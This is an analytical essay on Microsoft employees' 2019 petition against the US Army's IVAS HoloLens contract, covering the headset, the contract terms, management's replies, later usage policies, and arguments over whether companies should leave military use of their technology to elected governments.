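# The 2019 HoloLens protest at Microsoft, and whether staff petitions constrain military AI contracts

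## What were HoloLens and IVAS, and what makes a technology dual-use?

HoloLens was a see-through headset, sold by Microsoft from 2016, that overlaid computer images on the wearer's surroundings. In November 2018 the company signed an agreement with the US Army to develop it into a combat and training headset called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). In February 2019 some of Microsoft's employees petitioned the company to cancel the agreement. Their protest was part of a longer argument over who decides the military uses of technology that civilians also use. The issue arose again in 2026, when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) pressed AI companies over the limits they place on military customers.

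### The civilian headset

Microsoft shipped the first HoloLens to software developers in March 2016 for $3,000, and sold a business edition for $5,000. The headset was a complete computer with its own processors, battery and Wi-Fi. A depth camera and four other sensors scanned the surroundings while motion sensors followed the wearer's head. A dedicated chip combined the readings, so a virtual object stayed in place on a real table as the wearer walked around it. The lenses were transparent, so the wearer could still see the room, which is the main difference from virtual-reality goggles.

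The early uses were mostly specialised. Surgeons in Spain viewed scans on the headset while operating on a patient with a muscular tumour. Case Western Reserve University and the Cleveland Clinic developed an anatomy course for it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked with Microsoft on software that let scientists explore a three-dimensional model of the Martian surface around the Curiosity rover. Architects could view their designs at full scale. The headset also had games, including a shooter in which players aimed at invading robots by looking at them.

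Bloomberg's *Microsoft wins US$480M contract to provide U.S. army with augmented reality prototypes* (2018) reports that Microsoft had sold only about 50,000 HoloLens devices by the spring of that year, roughly half the number the Army might eventually buy. The US Army and the Israeli military already used HoloLens for training before IVAS, which was meant to extend its use to live combat.

### What the Army wanted

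The Army was open about its purpose from the start. In its 2018 notice inviting companies to compete, *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, it asked for products that would "accelerate lethal defensive and offensive capabilities" and welcomed commercial components. When the award became public, Bloomberg quoted a government description of the program's aim, which was to "increase lethality by enhancing the ability to detect ...".

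The Army pursued IVAS because its planners believed that, in close combat, some potential adversaries could find and shoot at American soldiers before the soldiers noticed them, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022). The planners drew up seven requirements for equipment that would restore the soldiers' advantage. Lethality was one, alongside communications, mobility, protection, situational awareness, survivability and training.

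This meant combining several devices into one. The soldier would wear a display over the eyes and a small computer and radio on the body. Thermal and low-light sensors would feed the display so that the headset worked by day and by night, and a compass and digital maps would handle navigation. For targeting, the headset would connect wirelessly to the rifle's sight and show the sight's picture in front of the soldier's eyes, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The soldier could then see where the weapon pointed without raising it to the face.

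Some of the Army's specifications went well beyond anything on sale. *Microsoft Wins $480 Million Augmented Reality Army Contract Amid Employee Protests* (Fleishman, 2018) lists several. Ideally, the night vision would detect a human-sized object 150 metres away, by starlight alone, with 90% accuracy. Machine learning would identify objects and targets, and other algorithms would suggest routes and warn of threats such as tripwires. The gear was to weigh no more than four pounds in total, and preferably about two. The Army also wanted the headset to monitor vital signs and check for concussion.

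Training was part of the plan, but it came second to fighting. In March 2019, at Fort Pickett in Virginia, soldiers and marines wearing the first prototypes cleared six rooms of a real building against virtual enemies, then watched replays of their performance with avatars. DOT&E observed the exercise and reported that the troops responded favourably. The U.S. Army later called IVAS a "fight first" system with the benefit of rehearsal and training in a notice to industry, *Request for Information (RFI) For Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) Next*. When the contract was awarded, Microsoft said augmented reality would give troops "more and better information to make decisions". This was accurate but incomplete, since many of those decisions were about whom to shoot and when.

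### The November 2018 award

The agreement dates from 20 November 2018, and the Army announced it eight days later. GovConWire's *Microsoft Wins $480M Army Augmented Reality Tech Prototyping OTA* (2018) puts its potential value at $479.1 million, and Chatterjee (2018), reporting for Reuters, puts it at $479.2 million; most accounts round to $480 million. The Army committed about $216 million of that at the outset, and Microsoft was to deliver about 2,550 prototypes over two years. Magic Leap, the main rival in consumer headsets, had also sought the work.

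The Army stated in its 2018 notice that it expected to choose a single company, and that if the prototypes succeeded, it could buy production headsets from that company without another competition. Bloomberg and Fleishman both put the possible purchase at more than 100,000 units. The agreement to build 2,550 prototypes was therefore probably the only competitive step toward equipping much of the Army's infantry. The production agreement followed in 2021, with a ceiling of almost $22 billion. Some later accounts conflate the two agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026), for example, attributes the $22 billion to the 2018 award.

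The deal was an "other transaction agreement", so called because it is something other than the usual kinds of transaction, such as a standard procurement contract or a grant. It is a binding contract, but it falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets out how federal agencies buy things and which clauses their contracts must contain. Officials and the company instead start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate terms, as *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains. It was published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

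Congress created this route partly to attract companies that find ordinary defence contracting too slow or too intrusive. The law allows it for prototypes under certain conditions, most commonly that a "nontraditional defense contractor" participates significantly. Microsoft counts as one in GAO's figures, despite its long history of selling software to the Pentagon. IVAS also closely fits the legal definition of a prototype project. The *Contracting Cone*, the Defense Acquisition University's guide for Pentagon buyers, includes a "novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes" in that definition.

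This route attracted the Army because it was fast. *Built for Speed* (Etemadi and Kamp, 2022), a case study of the program, estimated that a traditional competition typically takes more than a year from solicitation to award. The Army was still amending its IVAS notice in early September 2018 and had a signed agreement in November. Companies submitted white papers and then gave demonstrations, and the Army negotiated with its preferred supplier. The faster process also weakens outside scrutiny. It is exempt from several rules meant to promote transparency, accountability and competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and losing bidders have fewer places to complain.

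For a dispute over military use, the freedom to write contract terms from scratch matters more than the speed of contracting. A supplier that wanted to restrict what the Army did with its headset could have raised the point in negotiation, with fewer standard clauses in the way. It is unclear whether the Army would have accepted a restriction on a product whose stated purpose was to increase lethality.

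### Dual use, and three ways of supplying it

A dual-use technology, such as satellite navigation or encryption, has both civilian and military uses. HoloLens qualifies because its basic functions (mapping a space, tracking the wearer's head, and fixing an image to a point in the world) are useful to both soldiers and surgeons.

The label fits the underlying technology better than it fits any particular product made from it. IVAS in its intended final form was a military device that nobody would have bought for an operating theatre. The Army planned to get there in four steps, which it called capability sets. DOT&E set out the plan in its annual report for 2019:

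| Capability set | What Microsoft would supply | Prototypes | Delivery date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial HoloLens 2 with a commercial thermal sensor and military mapping software | 50 | March 2019 |
| 2 | Modified commercial headset with tactical radios and GPS | 300 | October 2019 |
| 3 | Ruggedised military design with built-in low-light and thermal sensors | 600 | June 2020 |
| 4 | Production-ready device for "enhanced squad lethality" | 1,600 | September 2020 |

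No row obviously marks the point where civilian technology becomes a weapon system. An engineer who improved head tracking for the commercial HoloLens 2 contributed to the first set without necessarily working on anything military, while an engineer who linked the display to a rifle sight would have known the work was military. The term "dual-use" is therefore of little help in assigning responsibility. How the supplier provides the technology matters more, because it determines what the supplier knows about the use and can do about it later.

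The simplest way is to sell the military the same product that everyone else buys. This is how armies came to train with ordinary HoloLens headsets. The supplier may know little about what the military will use it for, and its control mostly ends at the sale. It can refuse to sell more or withdraw software support, but the headsets already delivered will keep working for some time.

Building a version for the military is different, and IVAS is the clear example. The supplier knows the purpose in detail because the customer has to specify it, and the work needs the supplier's staff for years. By Etemadi and Kamp's figures, the Army had put about $672 million into Microsoft's work on IVAS by 2021, and nearly half of that paid for programming. Soldiers tried each version and the engineers revised it. The company, and to some extent its engineers, therefore has a strong position during development.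 That position weakens once the customer has the finished equipment. The Army also sought to limit its dependence on Microsoft by insisting on a government-owned system architecture and supplying some components itself.

A supplier can also provide the technology as a hosted service, keeping it on its own computers and letting the customer use it over a network. As long as the service lasts, the supplier can change the product, restrict some functions or suspend the account, and it may be able to see some of what the customer is doing. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, commonly sell access this way. The supplier has less control if the service runs inside a classified government network where the supplier cannot monitor its use, or if the contract forbids the supplier to cut it off.

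Real deals mix these arrangements. IVAS was a purpose-built headset, but it was based on a standard product and, as MeriTalk reported, needed Microsoft's Azure cloud services to operate. Microsoft also provided the network for the Fort Pickett exercise.

### Usage policies and the options open to staff

A usage policy, called an "acceptable use policy" in the Microsoft employees' 2019 letter, is a supplier's published rules on what customers may do with its product. It binds a customer only through the contract or licence that refers to it, and a large customer may negotiate different terms. A company that hosts a service can enforce its policy by suspending a customer who breaks the rules, but one that has sold a headset has to find out about the breach first, and may then have little remedy beyond suing or refusing to sell again.

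Employees do not write these policies or sign the contracts, so they have to persuade or pressure the people who do. The mildest method is an employee petition, a collective letter that asks management to change a decision but has no binding force. An employee can also ask to transfer to other work, which may ease their conscience but leaves the project intact if a colleague replaces them. Refusing the work puts more pressure on the company but is riskier for the employee, since most American employers can dismiss staff at will. An employee who resigns no longer risks dismissal but gives up the job and any further influence from inside.

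Staff can also form a union, which offers some protection in numbers. But American labour law requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, and mostly not over their choice of customers. Finally, staff can go public, with or without taking any of the other steps. Publicity brings in journalists, legislators and other customers, whom management may find harder to ignore than its own employees.

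Technology workers had protested in several ways in the months before the IVAS award. Fleishman recounted that Google employees resigned in May 2018 over an AI contract with the Pentagon, and that Amazon employees asked their chief executive in June to cancel a facial-recognition contract with firms that worked with immigration authorities. In October, an open letter in the name of Microsoft employees urged the company not to bid for a $10 billion military cloud contract. Microsoft could still stay out of that deal, but when the HoloLens petition came four months later, the IVAS agreement was already three months old. The Army received its first 50 headsets in March.

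## What did the employees demand, and how did Microsoft answer?

The HoloLens letter was Microsoft employees' third appeal against government work in eight months. Both sides had largely settled their positions by then, and much of what they wrote in February 2019 repeated, more firmly, what they had written the year before.

### The letters of 2018

In January 2018 Microsoft announced on its blog that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud service for public agencies, and that the service could speed up facial recognition. The post resurfaced in June, during the outcry over the government's separation of migrant children from their parents at the border. On 19 June employees sent the chief executive, Satya Nadella, an open letter, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract*. They asked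 him to cancel the $19.4 million ICE contract, to publish and enforce a policy against working with clients who violate international human rights law, and to commit to transparency and review of government contracts. More than 100 people signed, according to *CEO Satya Nadella Says He’s Against Family Separation* (Bach, 2018).

Management mostly answered by disputing the facts. Jason Zander, a vice president responsible for Azure, told staff on an internal forum that ICE was only moving email, calendars, messaging and documents to the cloud, and that the work involved no AI or facial recognition. Gizmodo pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the January announcement. Nadella publicly opposed family separation but kept the contract.

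The campaign continued for another month. In late July, at a question-and-answer session for interns, an employee handed Nadella a USB stick holding a petition with 500 signatures from staff and more than 300,000 from the public, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft employees present Nadella petition demanding company ends ICE contract*. Fight for the Future (2018), one of the campaign groups involved, also reported that over 500 employees had signed. A developer, Mat Marquis, cancelled his contract with Microsoft in protest, and the artist Jer Thorp withdrew from a company event. Microsoft still declined to drop ICE as a customer.

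The October letter was about the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon plan to move the whole military onto one company's cloud at a cost of up to $10 billion. Google had just withdrawn from the competition, and on 12 October a group of Microsoft employees published the letter anonymously, urging their company to do the same. According to Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract*, they quoted a Pentagon official who had described JEDI as "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". They also asked how the people who build and maintain a cloud service would know whether someone was using it to profile, watch or kill people.

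The writers did not say how many supporters they had, and Microsoft replied that it could not verify the letter. The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract* reports that Medium, the blogging site that hosted the letter, confirmed that the writers were Microsoft employees. They published it a few hours after the bidding deadline, too late to prevent Microsoft's bid.

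### Smith's three convictions

Nadella and Brad Smith, the company's president and chief legal officer, discussed the subject at a staff meeting on 25 October. The next day Smith published their position in a blog post, *Technology and the US military*. It was Microsoft's fullest statement during the dispute, and company spokespeople referred back to it in February.

Smith set out three convictions in the post. The first was that the people who defend the United States should have the nation's best technology, including Microsoft's. The second was that AI raises new ethical questions about weapons and warfare, and that the company would help address them through democratic processes. The third was that employees might disagree. Smith offered those who did "talent mobility", meaning that staff who wanted to work on something else, for any reason, could look for another job inside the company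 with help from human resources.

Smith gave two main reasons for staying in the market. The first was that the American military answers to civilian authorities (the executive branch, Congress and the courts), and that laws and public policy had repeatedly proved vital in governing new weapons. He also thought that a company that refused to sell would have less opportunity to influence how armed forces use the technology. No military, he wrote, wants to discover that machines have started a war, and governments need the advice of people who understand the machines. This second argument is easier to test. If selling gave Microsoft influence, one would expect to see it in limits on use or in contract terms, neither of which Smith promised.

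He said openly that the company had "readily decided" to pursue JEDI that summer. He did not mention IVAS, although he listed augmented reality among the technologies that raise "profoundly important issues". The Army had been taking proposals for the headset since the summer and signed the agreement with Microsoft less than four weeks after the post appeared. A HoloLens engineer who read the post closely would have learned that Microsoft wanted military work in general, but not that the Army might soon use HoloLens in combat.

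When the Army announced the award at the end of November, a Microsoft spokesperson told Fleishman that the contract extended a "longstanding, trusted relationship" with the Pentagon to a new area. The employees who wrote the February letter saw it as a break with the past.

### The letter of 22 February 2019

A small group of employees wrote the HoloLens letter to Nadella and Smith and posted it on an internal message board on Friday 22 February. They also released it on Twitter through an account called Microsoft Workers 4 Good, with a link where colleagues could sign. The account had first appeared at the end of January, in a dispute over the company's political donations, according to The Register's *Microsoft 'welcomes dialog' over HoloLens use by the military*.

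The contract was three months old by then, but Nadella was due to present the HoloLens 2 to the world's technology press in Barcelona that Sunday. The Register thought the timing was deliberate, and it very likely was. It worked, at least in getting the chief executive to answer in person.

BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* includes the full text. The three demands closely follow those of the ICE letter, but each is stricter:

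| | ICE letter, June 2018 | HoloLens letter, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | Cancel the Azure contract with ICE | Cancel the IVAS contract |
| The rule | Publish and enforce a policy against clients who violate international human rights law | Stop developing all weapons technology, and publish an acceptable use policy that says so |
| Oversight | Commit to transparency and review of government contracts | Appoint an independent, external ethics board with power to enforce the policy and publicly confirm compliance |

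A company could apply the 2018 rule by judging each government's conduct, and might well conclude that the US Army passed. The employees summarized the 2019 rule as "Intent to harm is not an acceptable use of our technology." Because this rule concerned the product rather than the client, it would have excluded weapons work for any army, however well that army behaved.

Their first reason was that Microsoft had never developed weapons before IVAS, though they accepted that it had licensed technology to the military. IVAS, they said, was "designed to help people kill". The headset itself would not fire anything, but the Army planned to connect it to the rifle's sight and had stated "increased lethality" as its objective. Smith had pointed in his post to Microsoft products on ships, aircraft and bases, but software on a warship is often the same software that offices buy. IVAS was custom work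 for combat, so the employees were right that the contract was different in kind.

The employees also argued that the headset would turn war into a "video game" and distance soldiers from bloodshed. This was their weakest argument, because they offered no evidence for it, and a soldier in close combat is within range of the enemy and sees the real surroundings through the lenses. The worry had some basis, though, since the Army wanted soldiers to rehearse against virtual enemies on the same equipment they would use in combat.

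Their complaint about information was stronger. Many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the contract existed, believing it would help people design buildings, learn surgery or play the piano. The employees wrote that these colleagues had lost the ability to decide what they worked on and were now "implicated as war profiteers". This was also their answer to Smith's offer of talent mobility. An engineer can only ask to leave a project after learning what it is for, and a transfer does not undo the work already done. Smith also promised only help in looking for another post, with no guarantee of getting one.

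This argument is limited because, by February, anyone on the HoloLens team could have read about the Army contract in the newspapers and asked to transfer. The complaint is strongest for work done before November 2018 and for general-purpose components whose later uses nobody could have listed in advance. The employees compared the policy they wanted to Microsoft's guidelines on accessibility and security, which engineers apply from the start of a project.

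### AETHER, the internal review body

Their last reason was that AETHER, Microsoft's committee on "AI and ethics in engineering and research", was "opaque to Microsoft workers" and too weak to prevent weapons development. The employees cited the IVAS contract as proof. Smith and Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft Research, had founded the committee in 2016 to advise senior leaders.

Horvitz had described the committee quite differently in a lecture ten months earlier. "This committee has teeth," he said, according to Boyle (2018) in *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics*. Microsoft had given up "significant sales" on the committee's recommendations and had written limits into other deals, such as a ban on using a product for face recognition. This counts against the claim that the committee was powerless. But Boyle's report names none of the lost customers, so staff had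 to take the committee's record on trust, which supports the complaint about secrecy.

IVAS looks like a case the committee should have examined under its own criteria. Since 2017, the committee had treated a proposed AI product as sensitive if its use or misuse had a significant probability of seriously injuring someone or infringing human rights, including the right to life, according to Horvitz in *Aether Committee*. The Army wanted the headset to use machine learning to identify targets. Either the reviewers did not examine IVAS, or they did and let it proceed, perhaps with conditions. Microsoft did not mention the committee in its answer to the letter, so employees could not tell which had happened.

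### How many people signed

The number of signatures grew over the weekend. On the Friday, BuzzFeed News and *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* (O’Brien, 2019) reported more than 50. The organisers claimed over 100 by the end of the first day (Truthdig, *Microsoft Workers Demand End to Army Contract in Powerful Letter*, 2019) and more than 250 by Monday 25 February (Windows Central, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella responds to Army HoloLens contract backlash*, 2019).

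The signers were a small share of Microsoft's staff. The company had about 131,000 full-time employees in June 2018, according to its annual report, so 250 signers made up about 0.19% of them. Even if all 250 worked in research and development, which employed about 42,000 people, they were only 0.6% of that group. The ICE petition had attracted about twice as many employees, though over five weeks. The Register compared the total unfavourably with the 3,000 people at Google who had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage.

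The later figures come only from the organisers, so they need some caution. But the count probably understates how many employees agreed, because it covers a single weekend and signing a letter that accuses one's employer of war profiteering takes some courage. It also does not show how many HoloLens engineers signed, which would matter more for the project than the overall share.

### Microsoft's reply

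Microsoft responded the same Friday. In a statement printed by GeekWire, a spokesperson said that the company had given the issue "careful consideration", appreciated feedback, and had heard from many employees during the autumn. The spokesperson added that Microsoft remained committed to providing technology to the Defense Department, "which includes the U.S. Army under this contract", and would stay engaged in the public debate on AI and the military. O'Brien observed that the company did not address the specific demands. That is true of the usage policy and the ethics board, which Microsoft did not mention, but the statement made fairly clear that the company would not cancel the contract.

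Nadella himself responded on Monday 25 February, the day after he launched the $3,500 HoloLens 2. At Mobile World Congress, a trade fair in Barcelona, he told CNN that Microsoft had made a "principled decision" not to "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies", because these institutions protect people's freedoms. He said Microsoft had been "very transparent about that decision" and would keep talking with employees.

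He said of the protest that what mattered was being "a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy", not "arbitrary action by a single company" or "50 people or 100 people or even 100,000 people" on the staff.

A hundred thousand people would have been about three quarters of Microsoft's workforce. Taken literally, Nadella was saying that staff opposition could not settle the question, however widespread it became. This went further than Smith's position in October, which treated disagreement as a matter of individual conscience and offered people a way out of the work. Nadella denied that employees had any standing to decide the policy together. He was also directly answering the letter's central sentence, in which the employees demanded "a say in how our work is used". Whether or not elected governments are the right place for such decisions, Nadella used that argument to put the contract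 beyond the reach of a petition.

His claim of transparency was only partly true. Microsoft had been open about its general policy since October, but the employees had complained that engineers did not know how their own work would be used. Neither Nadella nor the spokesperson responded to that complaint.

The reply also differed from management's response to staff over ICE. In June 2018 management had played down the technology, describing it as email and calendars. It could not easily play down a headset that the Army had ordered to make soldiers more lethal, so it defended the customer instead.

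### What became of the three demands

Microsoft did not grant the first demand. It kept developing IVAS, and in March 2021 it won the production agreement, which covered headsets for more than 120,000 soldiers, according to Fortune's *Microsoft wins $22 billion deal making headsets for U.S. Army* (2021). The argument over ICE also continued. *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub’s ICE Contract* (Bergen and Bass, 2019) reported that employees were circulating another letter in October 2019, this time about a contract held by GitHub, the software-hosting company that Microsoft owns.

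The second demand had two parts. Microsoft never agreed to the first, to stop developing weapons technology, as the 2021 agreement shows. It does publish usage rules, including an acceptable use policy, but they do not contain the commitment the employees wanted. The most detailed rules are in Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*. The April 2025 version forbids, among other things, social scoring, facial recognition for American state and local police, and continuous surveillance of individuals without their consent. No clause mentions weapons or military customers. One prohibits use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society", which read literally would exclude most of what an army does in combat. Microsoft, which alone decides whether a customer has broken the rules, plainly does not read the clause that way, since it sells these services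 to defence ministries.

Microsoft has enforced its rules against a military customer at least once. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance. Microsoft investigated and, on 25 September, cut the unit off from some cloud storage and AI services. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, his message to staff. "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer to our customers."

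This differs considerably from Nadella's position in 2019, because Microsoft was now withholding technology from the defence ministry of an elected government. The two positions are partly compatible, since Microsoft stopped only one use that broke its terms and kept the ministry as a customer, while Nadella had been rejecting a call to drop a customer's whole program. Even so, the 2025 decision shows that Microsoft was willing to judge how a democratic state's armed forces used its products, which is roughly what the employees had wanted a usage policy for. Microsoft set the limit at mass surveillance of civilians, however, rather than at weapons, as the employees would have done.

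Microsoft has not created the external board described in the third demand. In 2019 it formed an Office of Responsible AI, which took over AETHER's reviews of sensitive uses and made them more formal, but the office is part of the company. Microsoft came closest to outside scrutiny in the Israeli case, when it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The lawyers found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting and later suggested improvements to the company's procedures, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. But Microsoft chose the firm and decided what to do about the findings, and the investigators worked only from the company's business records because Microsoft does not open customers' files in such cases. A standing board with the power to enforce a policy would have been much more independent.

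In November 2025, after months of protests by employees and activists over Israel, Smith announced two further changes in a memo that GeekWire published. Microsoft would strengthen the human rights review it carries out before signing certain contracts. It also opened a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report, anonymously if they wish, how the company's technology is being developed or used. This gives employees some of the say that the 2019 signers asked for, but the channel is only for practices that may violate Microsoft's existing policies. An engineer's objection to IVAS in 2019 would not have qualified, because supplying the Army was company policy.

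## Should a company leave military use of its technology to elected governments?

Nadella gave CNN his reply in a few sentences, so testing it means filling in some steps. A fair reconstruction is:

1. Elected institutions have the authority to decide how a democracy defends itself, including which weapons its forces use.
2. A company that withholds technology from those institutions because it disapproves of the use puts its private judgement in the place of theirs.
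3. A company should not put its private judgement in the place of an elected institution's on a matter that is the institution's to decide.
4. So a company should not withhold technology from elected institutions because it disapproves of a military use.

Nadella did not state the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it, and he seems to have had something like it in mind when he rejected "arbitrary action by a single company". Smith had defended a broader version in July 2018 in *Facial recognition technology*, a Microsoft blog post calling for regulation of software that identifies people by their faces. He wrote that it made more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate the government.

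Smith's October post on the military also argued that a company that leaves the market loses influence over how armed forces use its technology, so a responsible company should stay. Unlike Nadella's argument about who has the right to decide, this one is about consequences, so it needs separate evidence.

### Authority over defence and the duty to supply

The first premise is the hardest to dispute, since even the employees who signed the letter were not asking to choose the Army's weapons. But the authority to decide on something is different from a right to other people's help in doing it. If a city council decides to build a bridge, for example, an engineering firm that declines to bid has not overruled the council.

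A government that wants more than voluntary cooperation can legislate for it. The Defense Production Act, for example, allows the US president to make companies give defence orders priority. The Army did not use that power for IVAS and instead invited companies to compete. A company may decline such an invitation because the profit is too small, so presumably it may also decline on moral grounds. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of AI, goes further and argues that the freedom to decline work one opposes is part of democracy. He says that states like China and North Korea are the ones that claim a right to force people to accept their offers. That is a fair point, although a corporation with 131,000 employees has a weaker claim to freedom of conscience than a single citizen.

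A refusal has less effect than the second premise implies. Microsoft could decline to build the headset, but the Army would still decide whether to have one, and Magic Leap had also wanted the work.

Nadella's word "withhold" adds to the confusion. *Microsoft's Moral Abdication*, a reply published the next day on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that Microsoft was developing new technology that the Army needed to make its soldiers more lethal, not holding back something it had already made. The distinction affects how much control the company has. Smith had written in July 2018 that a company can hardly regulate what outsiders build on its general infrastructure, but can manage a complete service or its own consultants' work much more tightly. IVAS was custom work by Microsoft's own engineers. However, the first 50 headsets were commercial HoloLens 2 devices with some additions,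 and refusing to sell those to the Army would have been withholding in the ordinary sense.

Nadella also called the policy a "principled decision" by Microsoft. If so, the company exercised private judgement in choosing to supply the Army, just as it would have in refusing. It can defend that judgement, but it cannot pass all responsibility for it to voters.

### What an election settles

Opinio Juris mainly objected that Nadella used democracy as a reason to stop thinking about consequences. It cited Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. When physicists there began to doubt the project, Oppenheimer persuaded them that political and military questions were for qualified people to settle, but he later spoke of having blood on his hands.

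This supports a modest conclusion, like the one Opinio Juris drew. It said it was not comparing the headset to the bomb, and it allowed that Microsoft might decide after reflection that IVAS was worth building, perhaps because it would help soldiers tell civilians from combatants. But it rejected the idea that selling to a democracy makes that reflection unnecessary. A Microsoft spokesperson had said that the company gave the issue "careful consideration", but Microsoft published only its general reasons for supplying the military, so nobody outside could tell whether it had considered this particular headset.

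Elected governments also sometimes break the law, and a supplier may share the responsibility. In his July 2018 post Smith committed Microsoft to the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which separate a company's responsibility to respect people's rights from the state's duty to protect people. IPIS, a Belgian research institute, observes that companies' responsibility in the arms trade has "somehow gone unnoticed" because states license exports so closely. That may be changing. *At the Crossroads of Business, Human Rights and Security* (2025) cites a June 2024 warning by UN experts that companies as well as states risked responsibility for human rights violations if they kept sending arms to Israel, whose government is elected.

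Scholars disagree about how harshly to judge the arms industry. In *Assessing arms makers' corporate social responsibility* (2007), Byrne argued that researchers had spared arms makers scrutiny because they saw the industry as an instrument of national sovereignty. He found that it failed ordinary standards of corporate conduct. Halpern and Snider dismissed his article as "more ideological essay than empirical analysis". One can accept their criticism and still think that a government order does not relieve a company of its own duties.

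Nadella spoke of institutions "that we have elected", but many of Microsoft's employees had not elected them. In his October post, Smith acknowledged that some employees worked in other countries or were citizens of them, and might not want to work on certain projects. An engineer who cannot vote in the United States cannot help remove the officials who decide how the Army uses the headset. That gives the engineer no right to direct American defence policy, but it does mean that management cannot tell the engineer to pursue the objection by voting.

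Even citizens have only an indirect say, through their votes, in whether the Army buys a headset. The philosopher Arnold (2025), in *The Democratic Case Against Corporate Activism*, rejects the view that a fair election makes every later government decision democratic. He imagines an official who wins fairly and then legislates exactly as a few billionaires wish. Nobody has alleged anything like that about IVAS, but voters were never asked about the program, and the Army awarded the contract through a procedure exempt from several of the usual transparency rules.

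### Vetoes, deterrence and less careful suppliers

The objections so far show that Microsoft was free to refuse, but not that refusing would have been wise. The case for deferring to governments is also stronger than Nadella's brief version of it.

The main reason to leave military use to elected governments is accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the Army but not Microsoft's chief executive. Private industry had also supplied the military with radar, jet engines and GPS, none of which "came with corporate veto power over military use", according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026).

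Arnold illustrates what is wrong with corporate vetoes of democratic decisions by imagining friends who vote to have dinner at a pizzeria, until the one who owns the car jangles the keys and suggests going somewhere else. His real-world example is Indiana in 2015, where companies including Apple and Salesforce threatened to reduce their business in the state over a religious freedom law that critics thought would permit discrimination against gay customers. The state senate had passed the law by 40 votes to 10, but legislators amended it about a week after the governor signed it. Arnold would allow companies to override a democratic decision only in response to truly severe injustice.

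A refusal to build IVAS would have been a much weaker veto than the one companies exercised in Indiana, where they used their economic weight to change a law. Microsoft's refusal would have left the law as it was, and the Army could have turned to another supplier. The comparison would be closer if Microsoft had threatened to cut off the Pentagon's email until the Army dropped the headset.

Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser, in *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*, share Arnold's worry about economic power but leave more room for companies to act. They would require a company that boycotts to have:

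- a cause of critical moral importance, such as widespread human rights violations
- a highly plausible way of succeeding
- a plan to minimise harm to bystanders, with compensation if the harm is serious
- no gentler means left to try
- public and reasonable demands.

They also apply these tests to boycotts of democratic states, and think a boycott that passes may even be obligatory. Cancelling IVAS in February 2019 to change Army policy would probably have failed the tests, because the headset was still a prototype, the employees pointed to no abuse, and the Army could have hired someone else.

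But Lechterman and colleagues also distinguish campaigns to change other people's behaviour from private choices to abstain, such as not buying meat. The employees' demand was closer to abstention, because they asked Microsoft to stop making weapons and made no demand of the Army. Abstention should have to meet a lower standard, though a large company's abstention is never entirely private.

Voters also do not clearly want companies to defer to elected governments. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies limit what the military does with their products as supported leaving the military free to decide. *Private Sanctions*, by Hart, Thesmar and Zingales, found that 61% of Americans thought firms should leave Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, regardless of the consequences. Polls do not give companies the authority to decide,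 and Russia is a poor test of whether people want companies to defer to democracies. Still, it is hard to argue that companies wrong the public by using their own judgement when the public often wants them to.

Deterrence is a separate reason for companies to supply the military. If the most capable companies in democracies abstain while rival states can order their own companies to cooperate, the rivals may end up better armed and readier to attack. The Army justified IVAS partly by saying that some potential adversaries could already spot and shoot at its soldiers first. Holding this view doesn't require trusting companies or procurement officers. An article in Small Wars Journal condemned setting rules for military AI by contract, but warned that it is also dangerous for suppliers to withdraw on their own. The deterrence argument is serious, but it depends on whether a given weapon works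 and whether anyone else could build it. It also has little to do with elections, since it would apply equally to a useful ally with no elected government.

Smith often argued, as he wrote in July 2018, that if one or several companies changed their practices, governments could keep buying from the rest. The Israeli case of 2025 offers some evidence for this. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces the Guardian's report that an Israeli military unit appeared to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the newspaper's first story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper.

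Refusing a contract has less effect if another supplier would take it, but that does not make participation right. The argument also assumes that the company staying in the market is more careful than its rivals. McEvoy, in *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers*, doubts that Western arms suppliers are more careful than competitors in China, Russia or Iran, and thinks economic and political interests explain how all of them behave. Microsoft announced no restriction on IVAS that a rival might have dropped.

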